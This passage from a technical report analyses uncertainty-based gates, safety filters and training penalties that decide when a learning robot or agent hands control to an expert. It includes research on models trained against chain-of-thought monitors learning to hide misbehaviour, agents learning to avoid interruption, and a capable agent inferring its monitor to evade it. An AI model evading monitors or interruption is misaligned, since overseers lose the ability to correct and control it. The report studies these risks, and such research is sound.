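Setting a threshold is hard here because the designer has no test tasks to tune it on. Danesh and colleagues therefore simulated the test. They trained a weakened novice, for example on 10 demonstrations when the real novice had 100, and ran it on the training tasks with the real novice serving as the expert. They tried a range of thresholds in this simulation and kept the best one.

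The rehearsal worked fairly well. Rules tuned this way came first in 14 of the 19 environments, and replacing the rehearsal with a perfect forecast of test performance improved results noticeably in only two. However, Danesh and colleagues left out environments where they could not get the weakened novice's performance on the training tasks to roughly match the real novice's performance on the test tasks, and they observed that the rehearsal performed poorly in many of those. The method also requires the designer to have some idea of how badly the novice will do after deployment, which is often not possible.

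No hand-over rule was best in more than 3 of the 19 environments. One of the stronger rules called the expert at random, regardless of uncertainty, with a probability tuned in the rehearsal. If a random rule can beat an uncertainty score, the designer learns little from the score about which steps need help.

Among the rules that did use a score, simple ones based on the novice's action probabilities outperformed Deep SVDD, a detector of unusual inputs, in 10 of the 19 environments. One of these simple rules calls the expert when the novice's two most likely actions have nearly equal probabilities. This result needs some caution because Danesh and colleagues ran the detector with default settings. They also describe its rule backwards in one passage, with the expert called when an input looks normal. If the code has the same error, the comparison would be unfair to the detector.

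To measure how much hand-over rules could still improve, Danesh and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an "oracle" rule with access to the expert and the test tasks. Simple rules scored nearly as well as the oracle in three environments, including a maze with a locked door, but well below it in all five robot-arm tasks. The smallest gap among those five was in a packing task, where the weakest oracle scored 0.83 and the best ordinary rule 0.73. In the other four, the oracle's advantage was at least 21 to 40%.

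The oracle results may also help explain why ordinary rules fail. In 15 of the 19 environments, an oracle did better when it received the raw observation in addition to the novice's internal activity and action probabilities. Danesh and colleagues infer that a novice trained only to act alone doesn't acquire uncertainty information that is easy to extract. If that is right, a gate that draws its score from the policy is at a disadvantage, and a designer may do better to fit the score separately.

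### A calibrated threshold and a trained fallback

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, fitted such a separate score for robots that see through cameras. Their system, UNISafe, also replaces the human expert with a fallback policy. A learned dynamics model first compresses the camera images into a list of numbers z and predicts how z will change after each action. In the robot-arm tasks, five small networks then learn to predict the next z, each as a bell curve with a centre and a width. The score is

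u = H(average of the five curves) − average of H(each curve),

where H is an entropy, a measure of how spread out a curve is. If all five networks predict the same wide curve, the two terms are equal and the score is zero, however noisy the outcome. If they predict narrow curves in different places, the average curve is much wider than any single one, and the score is high. The score therefore responds to disagreement and ignores noise on which the networks agree.

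Separating out the noise mainly avoided needless interventions. In one simulated task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. With UNISafe's score, 20% of runs failed and 8% ran out of time, compared with 18% and 28% for a score that did not separate out the noise.

Seo and colleagues set the threshold by conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to choose a threshold with a known false-alarm rate. For the block task they held out 100 runs. For each run they found the level that 95% of its steps stayed at or below, sorted the 100 levels from lowest to highest, and took the 96th as the threshold. In general, with N runs and a tolerated false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the level with rank (1 − α)(N + 1), rounded up.

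The method relies on a new run being exchangeable with the other 100, which means that every ordering of the 101 runs is equally likely. The new run's level is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 101, so the probability that it lies at or below the threshold is at least 96/101, or just over 95%.

This guarantee does not cover missed dangers. It holds for any score, even random numbers, because it depends only on the symmetry between runs. Whether dangerous steps score above the threshold depends on how well the score ranks them, and conformal prediction cannot improve that ranking.

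The guarantee also allows more false alarms than you might expect from the 95% figure. Up to 5% of the steps in an ordinary run, or three steps in a run of 60, may exceed the threshold, and each can trigger the gate. Seo and colleagues considered using the highest score in each run instead of the 95% level, but found that this set the threshold so high that too many unfamiliar steps fell below it.

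The exact threshold can matter a lot. On a simulated car whose dynamics were fully known, a filter with the calibrated threshold recognised 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe ones. Raising the threshold by 0.3 cut recognition of unsafe states to 43%. Lowering it by 0.3 had a much smaller effect, with the filter recognising 96% of unsafe states and 85% of safe ones.

When the gate fires, the fallback policy takes over. Seo and colleagues trained it inside the learned model to avoid both failures that appear in the data and steps on which the score exceeds the threshold ε. They combined the two in one safety margin,

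m = min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)},

where ℓ(z) is negative in a known kind of failure and κ is a positive constant. The margin is negative if either kind of trouble is present. Leaving out discounting, the safety value V is the worst margin that the robot will meet from here on, even if it does its best:

V = min{m, highest V that any action can reach next}.

V is set by the worst step, so later successes can't make up for it as they can in a return, which adds rewards together. The fallback policy picks the action that leads to the highest V. The gate blocks the task policy's action if the score exceeds ε or the next state's V is too low, so it can intervene while the robot is still in familiar states and has a way to stay in them.

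The task policy is not optimised against the score, but the fallback policy is. In the block task, Seo and colleagues trained the fallback for 200,000 iterations to find actions that keep u below ε, and this training can lead it into the score's blind spots, just as it can with a penalised policy. They propose an extra rule that halts the robot and asks for a person if the fallback's own action scores above ε. This check would also fail in a blind spot, since it relies on the same score.

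The results of the block task are below, as percentages of runs. The remaining runs ended in neither success nor failure. In the hard setting, Seo and colleagues varied the size, weight and friction of the blocks.

| Task policy | Setting | Success alone | Success with filter | Failure alone | Failure with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practised in the simulator, no penalty | Normal | 58 | 72 | 41 | 20 |
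| Practised in the simulator, no penalty | Hard | 48 | 64 | 52 | 22 |
| Imitated 200 safe runs, no penalty | Normal | 52 | 57 | 44 | 15 |
| Imitated 200 safe runs, no penalty | Hard | 17 | 38 | 58 | 31 |
| Learned from recordings with a penalty | Normal | 36 | 41 | 63 | 26 |
| Learned from recordings with a penalty | Hard | 5 | 41 | 95 | 36 |

The penalised policy was trained on r − λu, with λ = 0.5 and u the same kind of uncertainty score that the filter uses. On its own, the policy failed in 63% of normal runs and 95% of hard ones. Adding the filter reduced these rates to 26% and 36%. Seo and colleagues conclude that a filter protects the robot better than a penalty does.

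That is fair for this penalised policy, but the table is weaker evidence about penalties in general. The best unpenalised policy trained in the simulator, while the penalised one trained only on recordings. When Seo and colleagues trained on the recordings without a penalty, the policy did nothing meaningful, so there was no useful policy to add a gate to. The imitating policy is a closer match because it also learned offline, although only from safe demonstrations. Seo and colleagues also report just one value of λ, and a penalty's results can depend heavily on it.

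The filter sometimes reduced failures much more than it increased successes. In the normal setting, it cut the penalised policy's failure rate by 37 percentage points but raised its success rate by only 5. Nearly all the other runs ran out of time, with the filter intervening on about 60% of steps.

UNISafe also worked on a physical arm playing Jenga. Seo and colleagues replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower. With UNISafe as the filter, 8% of the replays failed, compared with 82% for a similar filter without an uncertainty score.

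### Late calls and needless calls

A gate can detect a failure correctly and still fire too late for anyone to prevent it. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, measured how often this happens with simulated robot arms. They saved the full state of the simulation every few steps, then restarted from each saved point several times to find out what would still have worked. They counted a point as recoverable if the robot had at least an even chance of finishing the task from there.

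One policy failed 66 times on a set of altered tasks. Only 14 of these failures included a point where the robot had at least an even chance of recovering if it carried on. Adding a short scripted recovery move as a second option raised that number to 34. In the other 32, even the earliest alarm would not have given the robot an even chance with either option. A skilled operator might have saved more of them, as the scripted move was crude and even reduced the chances of recovery in some other conditions.

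A run can also become unrecoverable quickly. One run was recoverable at step 48 but not at step 56, although it didn't officially fail until the time limit at step 220. By the usual measures, an alarm at step 60 would have been an early and correct detection, but it would have been useless to an operator who had only those two options.

Needless calls have a cost too. Suppose the only response to an alarm is to stop the robot and start again. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues derive the share of successful runs that a gate can afford to interrupt before it does more harm than good. In simplified form,

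f* = (failing runs / successful runs) × (cost saved per failing run / cost of a needless stop).

If 5% of runs fail, there is one failing run for every 19 successful ones. If the gate saves half a reset's worth of time per failing run and a needless stop wastes a full reset's worth, the gate saves time overall only if it interrupts less than 1/19 × 0.5, or about 2.6%, of the successful runs. Using figures from their own experiments, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues found that even a detector that stopped every failing run immediately could interrupt only 2.0 to 3.3% of successful runs before false alarms outweighed the benefit. A simple monitor tuned to a 5% false-alarm rate was worse than no monitor.

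These figures are so low because a failure in the experiments only wasted time. If each failure in the example also caused damage equivalent to ten resets, and the gate prevented that damage, the acceptable share would rise from 2.6% to about 55%. A threshold that is far too cautious for stacking blocks may therefore be sensible for a robot on a staircase, where a failure can cause damage.

The right threshold also depends on whether an alarm triggers an automatic response or alerts a person. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) describes a monitor for software agents that uses learned rules about repetitive behaviour, not an uncertainty score. At a strict threshold, the monitor raised no false alarms but caught only 11.3% of failures. At a looser one, it caught 85.2%, and 86.4% of its alarms were correct. The paper recommends the strict threshold for automatic resets and the looser one for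 alerting a person, who can dismiss a false alarm.

Another option is to train a separate policy to decide when to call for help. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), such a policy outperformed threshold-based alerts in a simulated exploration task. In a study with a physical robot, it improved exploration and reduced the supervisors' workload. But people trusted the threshold slightly more, perhaps because its alerts came at predictable moments, such as when the robot stopped. Unlike a fixed threshold, a learned policy also needs training, with help either available or simulated.

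### Thresholds from the wrong data

Conformal calibration assumes that the runs after deployment are exchangeable with the held-out ones, but the policy itself can break this assumption. Designers often take the held-out runs from the same collection as the training data, which an earlier controller or a human operator may have produced. A policy trained on r alone can go outside that data, like the delivery robot that heads for a yard missing from it. The 95% figure then applies to runs that the robot no longer makes. The gate may fire constantly on unfamiliar but harmless ground, or fail to fire in a blind spot that no calibration run came near. UNISafe's filter also changes the runs, since the fallback policy leads the robot to states that the task policy would not have reached alone.

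Calibrating on supervised runs of the finished policy, with the gate switched on, would make the calibration runs more like those in deployment, but it would have to be repeated after every retraining. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes fixed thresholds as impractical while a policy is still learning, because the size of the scores changes with the policy and nobody knows it in advance. It instead uses a threshold that follows a percentile of recent scores. Such a threshold could be dangerous after deployment. If the robot strayed into unfamiliar terrain and stayed there, the run of high scores would raise the threshold, and the gate would hand over control less often just when the robot needed help.

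*TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts with a hand-over threshold calibrated on successful runs, then adjusts it according to what the expert does after taking over. If the expert's first move reverses what the robot was just doing, the hand-over probably came too late, so the method lowers the threshold. If the expert makes no such reversal and the policy would have chosen nearly the same actions, the hand-over probably came too early, so the method raises the threshold. The method is designed to collect better demonstrations for further training, but a designer could use the same signals to tune the threshold for safety.

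However, Zhao and colleagues' procedure adjusts the threshold only after runs that included a hand-over. This kind of tuning can correct for hand-overs that came too late or were unnecessary, but a failure without a hand-over would never lower the threshold unless someone reviewed the runs without one.

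## Does a gate left out of training fail more benignly?

Failing more benignly here means that a larger share of the policy's errors trigger a hand-over and so stay visible. A hand-over records a situation that the policy could not handle, which the designer can learn from, while a silent failure goes unrecorded until someone notices the harm. A policy trained on r alone makes mistakes for reasons unrelated to u, so most of them should have high scores and trigger a hand-over. Training on r − λu removes the mistakes with high scores, so those that remain are mostly ones the score fails to detect. The gated policy may still attempt far more harmful actions than the penalised one.

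### A model of both uses

The following model is original to this report. Suppose n flawed behaviours come up during training, and each looks better in the learned model than any sound behaviour. The uncertainty score should be high for every flawed behaviour, but each has an independent probability m of wrongly scoring low. Sound behaviours always score low.

When uncertainty is used only as a gate, training selects the flawed behaviour that looks best. The uncertainty score misses this behaviour with probability m, in which case the policy fails silently. Otherwise, with probability 1 − m, the gate triggers a hand-over.

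Now suppose the designer uses a decisive penalty instead, one large enough to push every flagged behaviour below the sound ones. Training then picks the best-looking behaviour that the score missed, if there is one. The probability that the score missed at least one of the n is

1 − (1 − m)ⁿ,

and in that case the policy fails with nobody called. If the score caught all of them, training settles on a sound behaviour and the policy acts safely alone. With m = 0.01, the outcomes are as follows.

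| | Gate only, any n | Penalty, n = 5 | Penalty, n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent failure | 1% | 4.9% | 63.4% |
| Hand-over | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| Sound autonomous action | 0% | 95.1% | 36.6% |

The gate has fewer silent failures whenever n is larger than 1, but it also calls the expert almost every time. If a hand-over costs h and a silent failure costs C, the gate's expected cost is mC + (1 − m)h, and the penalty's is [1 − (1 − m)ⁿ]C. The penalty is cheaper when

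h/C > 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ⁻¹.

The exponent is n − 1 because both designs fail if the score misses the best-looking flaw. If the score catches it, the gated robot pays for a call, while the penalised one risks a miss among the other n − 1. At m = 0.01, the break-even ratio of call cost to failure cost is 0.039 for n = 5 and 0.63 for n = 100. If a call costs $5 of an operator's time and a failure costs $50, the ratio is 0.1, so the penalty is cheaper with 5 flaws and the gate is cheaper with 100. If a failure costs $5,000, the gate is cheaper in both cases.

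### Relaxing the assumptions

The number of flaws that training compares, n, may be far smaller than the number that exist. A short training run, or a KL penalty that ties the policy to its starting point, can keep n small. When nm is well below 1, the penalised policy's silent-failure rate is roughly nm, so halving n lowers that rate about as much as halving the miss rate, m.

Independence is a more doubtful assumption. Suppose the score misses 10% of flaws in a tenth of situations, for example whenever the camera faces the sun, and none elsewhere. The average miss rate and the gate's silent-failure rate are both still 1%. But with n = 100, the penalised policy now fails silently in about 10% of cases instead of 63.4%, and the break-even ratio drops from 0.63 to 0.09. If the score misses either all the flaws in a situation or none, both designs fail silently 1% of the time. The penalty is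 then better however small the burden of a call, since it replaces every hand-over with sound action.

Clustering of this kind is common in a related setting. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) studied language models that make several attempts at a problem and submit one that passes a check. One model solved mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would solve 96% of them, but the per-problem rates implied only 61% because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Using an average rate and assuming independence can therefore overstate what repeated draws will find, and the 63.4% in the table is probably too pessimistic about penalties for the same reason.

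The model also assumes that the score is as likely to miss an attractive flaw as any other. In practice, a single gap in the data may make a behaviour look better than it is and also make the ensemble agree about it. If the best-looking of five flaws has a 20% chance of being missed and the others still have 1%, the gate fails silently 20% of the time and the penalised policy 23%, so most of the gate's relative advantage is gone. The break-even ratio stays at 0.039 because it depends only on the other four flaws. On HalfCheetah, the score ranked errors less well on policies that exploited the learned model, which suggests that this concern is real.

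The miss rate can also change as the policy improves. Iyengar confirmed, across three sets of programming problems, an earlier finding that automatic tests accept a larger share of wrong programs when more capable models write them. For checks that give a numerical score, Iyengar attributes the rise to how the threshold is calibrated. A designer who replaces a policy with a stronger one should therefore expect to recalibrate the gate, even if the score has not changed.

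Finally, the model makes the penalty look better than it usually is by assuming that it removes every flaw the score catches without ruling out anything good. In the earlier example with four plans, a λ large enough to eliminate the bad plans also eliminated the best one. With a smaller λ, the reward from some flaws that the score caught may still outweigh the penalty, and without a gate nobody is called when the policy acts on them. The model similarly favors the gate by assuming that the expert never makes a mistake.

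### Choosing by a measure and rewarding it

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people optimise for it. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish several ways this happens in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, and two of them help explain the difference between a gate and a penalty.

The regressional effect occurs even without an adversary. If a measure equals the true goal plus random noise, choosing cases that score high also chooses cases with lucky noise. If the goal and the noise are both normally distributed with equal variance, a candidate that scores 4 points above average on the measure is, on average, only 2 points above average on the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that no inexact measure avoids this effect. It applies to a gate too, because some actions score below the threshold by luck.

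The adversarial effect involves an agent with different goals, whose actions respond to the measure. One way to create it is to pay the agent for the measure, which Manheim and Garrabrant write as

new goal = old goal + the regulator's measure.

The penalised reward adds a measure, −λu, to the old goal, r. Training can then favour behaviour that lowers u without lowering the danger. This kind of failure is called a cobra effect, after a story about colonial India in which officials paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money.

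A gate is closer to the simplest case in their paper, in which a regulator permits every state where the measure passes a threshold. That case allows the regressional effect and an extremal effect, in which the measure stops working far from the data it was based on. The policy would need information about the gate and a reason to avoid it before it could work against it. A policy for a robot arm has neither if the gate was absent from training. A capable language-model agent might have both, even if the score is kept out of the reward. It could read about its monitor in a document or infer from earlier interruptions that one exists, and the goal it is pursuing could give it a reason to avoid being interrupted.

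### Holding a test back or training on it

In the earlier example of a test for misaligned models, a model that passed had a 50% chance of being aligned if the designer kept the test out of training, and about a 10% chance if the designer trained on it. Matt MacDermott, who published the example in 2025, explains the difference with two people who each want to give a fortune to a French speaker, and who test for French by asking people to translate one phrase. One stops strangers in the street, and whoever translates the phrase first probably speaks French. The other puts up a poster announcing the test and the prize, and the first passer-by looks the phrase up and passes.

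A published reply puts the two approaches into one formula. In odds form, Bayes' rule gives

odds(aligned, given a pass) = [P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned)] × odds(aligned).

The ratio in brackets is the strength of the test. With MacDermott's numbers, a test kept out of training has strength 0.9/0.1 = 9, and the starting odds are 1/9. Multiplying them gives odds of 1, which is a probability of 50%. If training on the test makes every model pass, the strength falls to 1 and the odds stay at 1/9, which is a probability of 10%.

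The reply's objection is that training can change the last term as well. Suppose that training on the test makes the test worthless but also teaches models something real, raising the share of aligned ones from 10% to 60%. Then 60% of the models that pass are aligned, compared with 50% when the test is left out of training. If training only weakens the test, from a strength of 9 to 3, the aligned share has to rise only from 10% to 25% for the two approaches to tie. In general, training on the test is better if it multiplies the starting odds of alignment by more than it divides the test's strength.

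The reply also suggests that training pressure might improve the starting odds if it comes early. A model's values may settle while the model is still too weak to fake a test, so pressure at that stage could change the values themselves. Retries also cost money, since MacDermott's test passes 18% of models and the designer therefore needs an average of between five and six full training runs to get one that passes. The reply refutes the general rule that holding a test back is always better, but it doesn't show how often the exceptions occur, because it reports no experiment on how much training on a test raises the share of aligned models.

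*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a forum post from 2026, takes the argument for training further. CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a language model writes out before it answers. The post argues that every grade used in training is an imperfect stand-in for what developers want, so they have to choose which stand-ins to train on and which to hold back. It also collects experiments in which training against a strong detector mostly produced honest models, while training against a weak one produced models that evaded it. Models kept close to their starting point were also more likely to be honest.

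The simple model above predicts that pattern. With n = 100, lowering the miss rate from 1% to 0.01% cuts the penalised policy's silent-failure rate from 63.4% to 1%. But developers need a way to tell which case they are in. The post quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's warning that optimising against a detector of bad thoughts favours both better thoughts and thoughts that are harder to detect. Bronson Schoen, another researcher it quotes, responds to the argument for training by saying that it is essential to hold a detector out of training. Without one, a model that has stopped misbehaving looks the same as one that has learned to hide its misbehaviour. The post favours training on several detectors and keeping others for evaluation. AI laboratories already do something similar in some cases, by hiding a model's written reasoning from the system that grades its answers.

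### From one verdict to many decisions

The odds formula also applies to single decisions if "pass" means that the gate stays closed and "aligned" becomes "sound". As an invented example, suppose 90% of the actions that a policy proposes are sound, and the gate stays closed for 95% of the sound ones and 10% of the harmful ones, a strength of 9.5. When the gate stays closed, the odds that the action is sound are 9 × 9.5 = 85.5 to 1, a probability of 98.8%. Now suppose the designer also uses the gate's score as a training penalty. The share of sound proposals rises to 98%, but the gate stays closed for 99% of sound actions and 66% of harmful ones, which reduces its strength to 1.5. The odds are then 49 × 1.5 = 73.5 to 1, a probability of 98.7%. The actions that pass are about as safe as before, and hand-overs fall from 13.5% of decisions to 1.7%. Showing that training weakens the gate is therefore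 not enough to show that a gate left out of training fails more benignly.

In other respects a gate is safer than the test in MacDermott's example. A designer whose model fails that test draws another from the same doubtful source, whereas a gate that fires hands the decision to an expert, who is presumably much better than another draw from the policy. MacDermott also assumes that a failing model needs only a tiny change to pass. That may be true of a language model that can rephrase an answer, but a robot has to physically reach a state where the score is low, and there may be no such state nearby.

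The comparison makes the gate look better than it is, for two reasons. First, MacDermott's test produces one result per model, while a deployed policy makes thousands of decisions that share the same weaknesses. If a warehouse robot's route crosses a blind spot, the robot will cross it on every delivery, so a 1% chance of missing a behaviour is not a 1% failure rate on each run. Second, his test is meant to detect bad aims, whereas an uncertainty score detects ignorance. If a policy has learned from plenty of data to do something harmful, its uncertainty score may be low, and the gate would not trigger a hand-over.

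### Pressure that remains on a gate

Designers can leave the score out of the reward and still optimise against it in other ways, often without intending to.

The simplest option when the gate fires is to let the policy try again. If every proposal is harmful and the score misses each one independently with probability m, the chance that one gets through within k tries is 1 − (1 − m)ᵏ. This is the same formula as for the penalty, with tries in place of flaws. At m = 0.01, the chance of a silent failure is 4.9% within five tries and 63.4% within a hundred.

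Usually some proposals are sound, and Iyengar's formula covers that case. Let a be the probability that a proposal is both sound and accepted, and s the probability that it is accepted at all. After N tries, the probability of ending with a sound action is

(a/s)(1 − (1 − s)ᴺ).

The second factor is the chance that the gate accepts something, and it approaches 1 as the number of tries grows. The first, a/s, is the share of accepted actions that are sound, and no number of tries can raise the product of the two factors above it. Suppose 30% of proposals are sound and the gate accepts 95% of sound proposals and 5% of harmful ones. Then a = 0.285, s = 0.32 and a/s is 89%. With one try, 28.5% of decisions end in sound action, 3.5% in silent failure and 68% in a hand-over. With unlimited tries, there are no hand-overs and 11% end in silent failure.

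In that example, an accepted action is equally safe after one try or fifty because every decision is equally hard. When difficulty varies, retries make accepted actions less safe on average. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) models easy and hard tasks with a check that sometimes accepts wrong answers. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with 90% of proposals sound, half are hard, with 1% sound, and the gate has the same error rates as before. Then 94% of the actions accepted on the first try are sound. The hard tasks, where the policy most needs help, get the most retries. With unlimited retries, every hard task eventually gets an accepted action, 84% of those actions are harmful, and the overall share of accepted actions that are sound falls to 58%.

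A small cap limits the damage. The probability that a harmful proposal gets through in k tries is at most k times m, so with three tries at m = 0.01 it is at most 3%.

*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) proves a result about majority votes over independent checks of the same candidate, and warns that the theorem does not cover sampling new candidates, which is a form of search. Repeating a check helps only if the repeats make separate mistakes. A fixed ensemble always gives the same input the same score, so rerunning it adds nothing. Different checks can also share errors. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems were accepted by at least six of eight language models acting as judges.

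Planning at run time adds a different kind of pressure, because the system keeps searching for better actions after training has ended. In *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2026) added a planner to trained policies for a simulated reaching arm and a hopping robot, without changing the policies' networks. At each step, the planner looked for better actions by simulating the future in the learned dynamics model, with small disturbances added to make the predictions pessimistic. It stopped a simulation early when two members of the ensemble disagreed by more than a threshold. On the reaching arm, planning with this cut-off made the policy more robust to changes in the arm's mechanics, while planning without it did worse than the original policy.

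So a policy that never exploited the learned model in training can later be paired with a planner that does. The cut-off helped, which suggests that ensemble disagreement can remain useful under at least this much search. But every plan the planner compares is another chance to find a bad one with a low disagreement score, and a gate that uses the same ensemble would probably stay closed for it. Iyengar's analysis also bears on whether a planner should accept any plan below the threshold or insist on the one with the lowest score. Insisting on the lowest score is safer if the lowest scores belong to familiar situations, but more dangerous if they belong to blind spots.

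Designers also apply optimization pressure when they choose among finished policies. A designer who trains twenty policies and deploys the one with the fewest hand-overs will tend to pick one that is fairly competent but also somewhat lucky, because its errors happen to fall where the gate doesn't trigger. Taking the first policy that stays below a fixed limit selects less for luck, but the pressure from selection can also be strong. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found a similar relationship between measured and true reward for reinforcement learning and for picking the best of many samples.

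Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, estimate how much pressure an imperfect measure can support. They study a reward model fitted to M comparisons between answers, and prove that, in their idealised setting, the true gain from optimising against it is at most

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the spread in the true quality of the answers, K is the KL divergence of the policy from its starting point, and p is the share of answers relevant to a given prompt. With p = 0.01 and 300,000 comparisons, the data limit the gain to about 4.2σ. Ten times as many comparisons raise the limit only to 4.7σ. The recommended K is about log(pM), since moving further risks over-optimisation. In experiments with a large reward model as the judge, the predicted shape fitted well both for picking the best of several answers and for shifting the policy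 gradually. The theorem is about rewards, not uncertainty, but a hand-over rate measured on a limited set of test runs is also noisy, so the number of policies a designer can safely compare by it seems likely to depend on the number of runs in much the same way.

Training pressure is least visible when the score is computed from the policy's own internal features. Training on r keeps the information in those features that affects reward and allows the rest to disappear. If wet floors never mattered in training, the network may represent a wet floor and a dry one almost identically, and the score will be as low for one as for the other. Training on the task creates this blind spot even though nobody optimised the score. Danesh and colleagues had difficulty extracting uncertainty from their novices, which is consistent with this. A score with its own network and training objective at least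 partly avoids the problem, and a second, independent score may catch some of what the first one misses.

### A policy that was never taught caution

The main objection to the gate is that it hands over too often. In the table above, the gated policy fails silently only 1% of the time because it hands over the other 99%. If the policy is uncertain almost everywhere, the expert performs nearly all of the task, and where no expert is available the robot stops. The alarms also become uninformative, because an operator who hears one at every step cannot tell a dangerous step from a merely unfamiliar one.

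How serious the objection is depends on how often training on r alone prefers a flawed behaviour. Call this share of decisions q, and suppose that both designs act soundly in the rest. With q = 0.02 and m = 0.01, the gated policy calls the expert in about 2% of decisions and fails silently in 0.02%. A penalised policy with n = 100 never calls, but fails silently in about 1.3%. With q = 0.9, the gated policy calls in 89% of decisions. The break-even ratio h/C is the same in both cases, but h may be higher when q = 0.9, because an operator who can easily answer two calls per hundred decisions may be overwhelmed by eighty-nine.

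Overworked experts also make mistakes. If the expert errs in a fraction e of hand-overs, and each error does as much harm as a silent failure, then e plays the same role in the model as h/C. Even if hand-overs have no other downside, a gate loses its advantage over the penalty once the expert errs in more than 3.9% of them with n = 5, or more than 63% with n = 100. A gate therefore justifies its heavy use of experts mainly where training has many chances to find a blind spot.

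Earlier experiments suggest that q depends mostly on how the policy learned its task. In Seo and colleagues' block task, unpenalised training on recordings did not produce a policy worth gating, but practice in a simulator produced a useful one. Practice can also teach some caution without exposing the score to training, as it did for Singi and colleagues' robot. For dangers too expensive or too unfamiliar to simulate, the choice is again between frequent calls for help and a penalty that may hide some failures.

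## How the learning algorithm responds to a gate in training

A gate in training can shape a policy even when the reward formula has no uncertainty term, because each hand-over changes which action the robot executes and the rewards that follow. Whether the policy adapts to the gate depends on how much reward a hand-over brings compared with acting alone, and on which action the algorithm credits with the result.

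### Avoiding or seeking the expert

Suppose that in some situation acting alone has an expected return of V_A, a hand-over has an expected return of V_H, and the gate fires with probability p. The policy's expected return is

(1 − p)V_A + pV_H = V_A − p(V_A − V_H).

The policy gains by keeping the gate closed if a hand-over yields a lower return than acting alone, and by triggering the gate if it yields a higher one. The policy therefore has an incentive to change p unless the two returns are equal.

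Both returns measure only the training reward, which may leave out what the expert cares about. If the reward has no penalty for scratching floors, an expert who stops a robot from scratching one only slows it down, and the policy gains by avoiding the expert. If the expert is better at the rewarded task, the policy gains by seeking help. HULA's rival, for example, learned to head for the cells where it would call for help. A fixed penalty per call lowers V_H by the same amount everywhere, so it can make the policy indifferent to calling in one situation while the policy still seeks or avoids help in others.

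*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives an example of avoidance. A warehouse robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person shuts it down and carries it in, so it gets no reward. Carrying therefore yields roughly 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay inside, although its owner considers carrying more important.

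Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it ends up with a policy that would be optimal without further interruptions. Such a policy neither avoids nor seeks the expert. They proved that Q-learning, a standard algorithm, has this property and that the closely related Sarsa lacks it but gains it with a small change.

### Four ways to learn from a replaced action

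Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, generalised this result. The usual model of reinforcement learning, a Markov decision process, assumes that the robot executes whatever action its policy selects. Their modified-action version adds a function P_A(a | π, s), the probability that the robot executes action a in situation s when its policy is π. For an uncertainty gate, it would be

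P_A(a | π, s) = π(a | s)·1[u(s,a) < τ] + g(s)·π_E(a | s).

The first term covers proposals that pass the gate, since 1[…] equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In the second term, g(s) is the probability that the policy's proposal triggers the gate, and π_E is the expert's policy. P_A can depend on the whole policy, so the model also covers a supervisor who inspects a network's internal activity before letting it act.

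Three of the four learners that Langlois and Everitt compare keep an estimate Q(s,a) of the return from each action. After the robot executes a, receives r and arrives in s′, the algorithm moves Q(s,a) towards a target:

- **Q-learning** uses r + γ max Q(s′,a′), which assumes the best available action comes next.
- **Virtual Sarsa** uses r + γQ(s′,a′), where a′ is a draw from the policy's own proposals.
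- **Empirical Sarsa** uses the same formula, but a′ is the action that the robot executes next, after any intervention.
- **Black-box reward maximisation** has no target for single steps. It runs whole policies with the gate in place and favours those with the highest total reward. Evolution strategies, which repeatedly vary a policy and select the better versions, work this way.

The delivery robot illustrates the difference, with new invented numbers. At a junction, it can take the corridor, which earns 7, or go to the yard's entrance, which earns nothing yet. From the entrance, crossing fast earns 10, crossing slowly earns 9 and turning back earns 2. The uncertainty score is high for a fast crossing but mistakenly low for a slow one. When the policy proposes a fast crossing, the gate makes the robot turn back 90% of the time and lets it through the other 10%. Proposing a fast crossing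 therefore earns 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.8 on average.

Q-learning updates its estimate for an action only when the robot executes that action, so its estimates at the entrance are 10, 9 and 2. It uses the largest to value the yard at 10, so the robot heads there, but the gate turns it back most of the time. Virtual Sarsa does the same because its policy also proposes the fast crossing, so both algorithms learn what they would have learned without a gate.

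Empirical Sarsa averages over what actually happens at the entrance, so it values the yard at 2.8 and takes the corridor. But if it were at the entrance, it would propose the fast crossing, because its estimate for that action is still 10. Its estimates account for interventions in later situations but not in the current one. Black-box maximisation compares the totals, 2.8, 7 and 9, and chooses the slow crossing, which the gate fails to catch.

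| Learner | Route | Proposal at the entrance | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Yard | Cross fast | 2.8 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Corridor | Cross fast, if it gets there | 7 |
| Black-box maximisation | Yard | Cross slowly | 9 |

Langlois and Everitt use "adversarial state incentive" for the incentive to steer towards situations with less intervention. An adversarial policy incentive is the incentive to favour proposals, or even a network structure, that avoid an intervention in the current step. Empirical Sarsa has only the state incentive, black-box maximisation has both, and the other two learners have neither.

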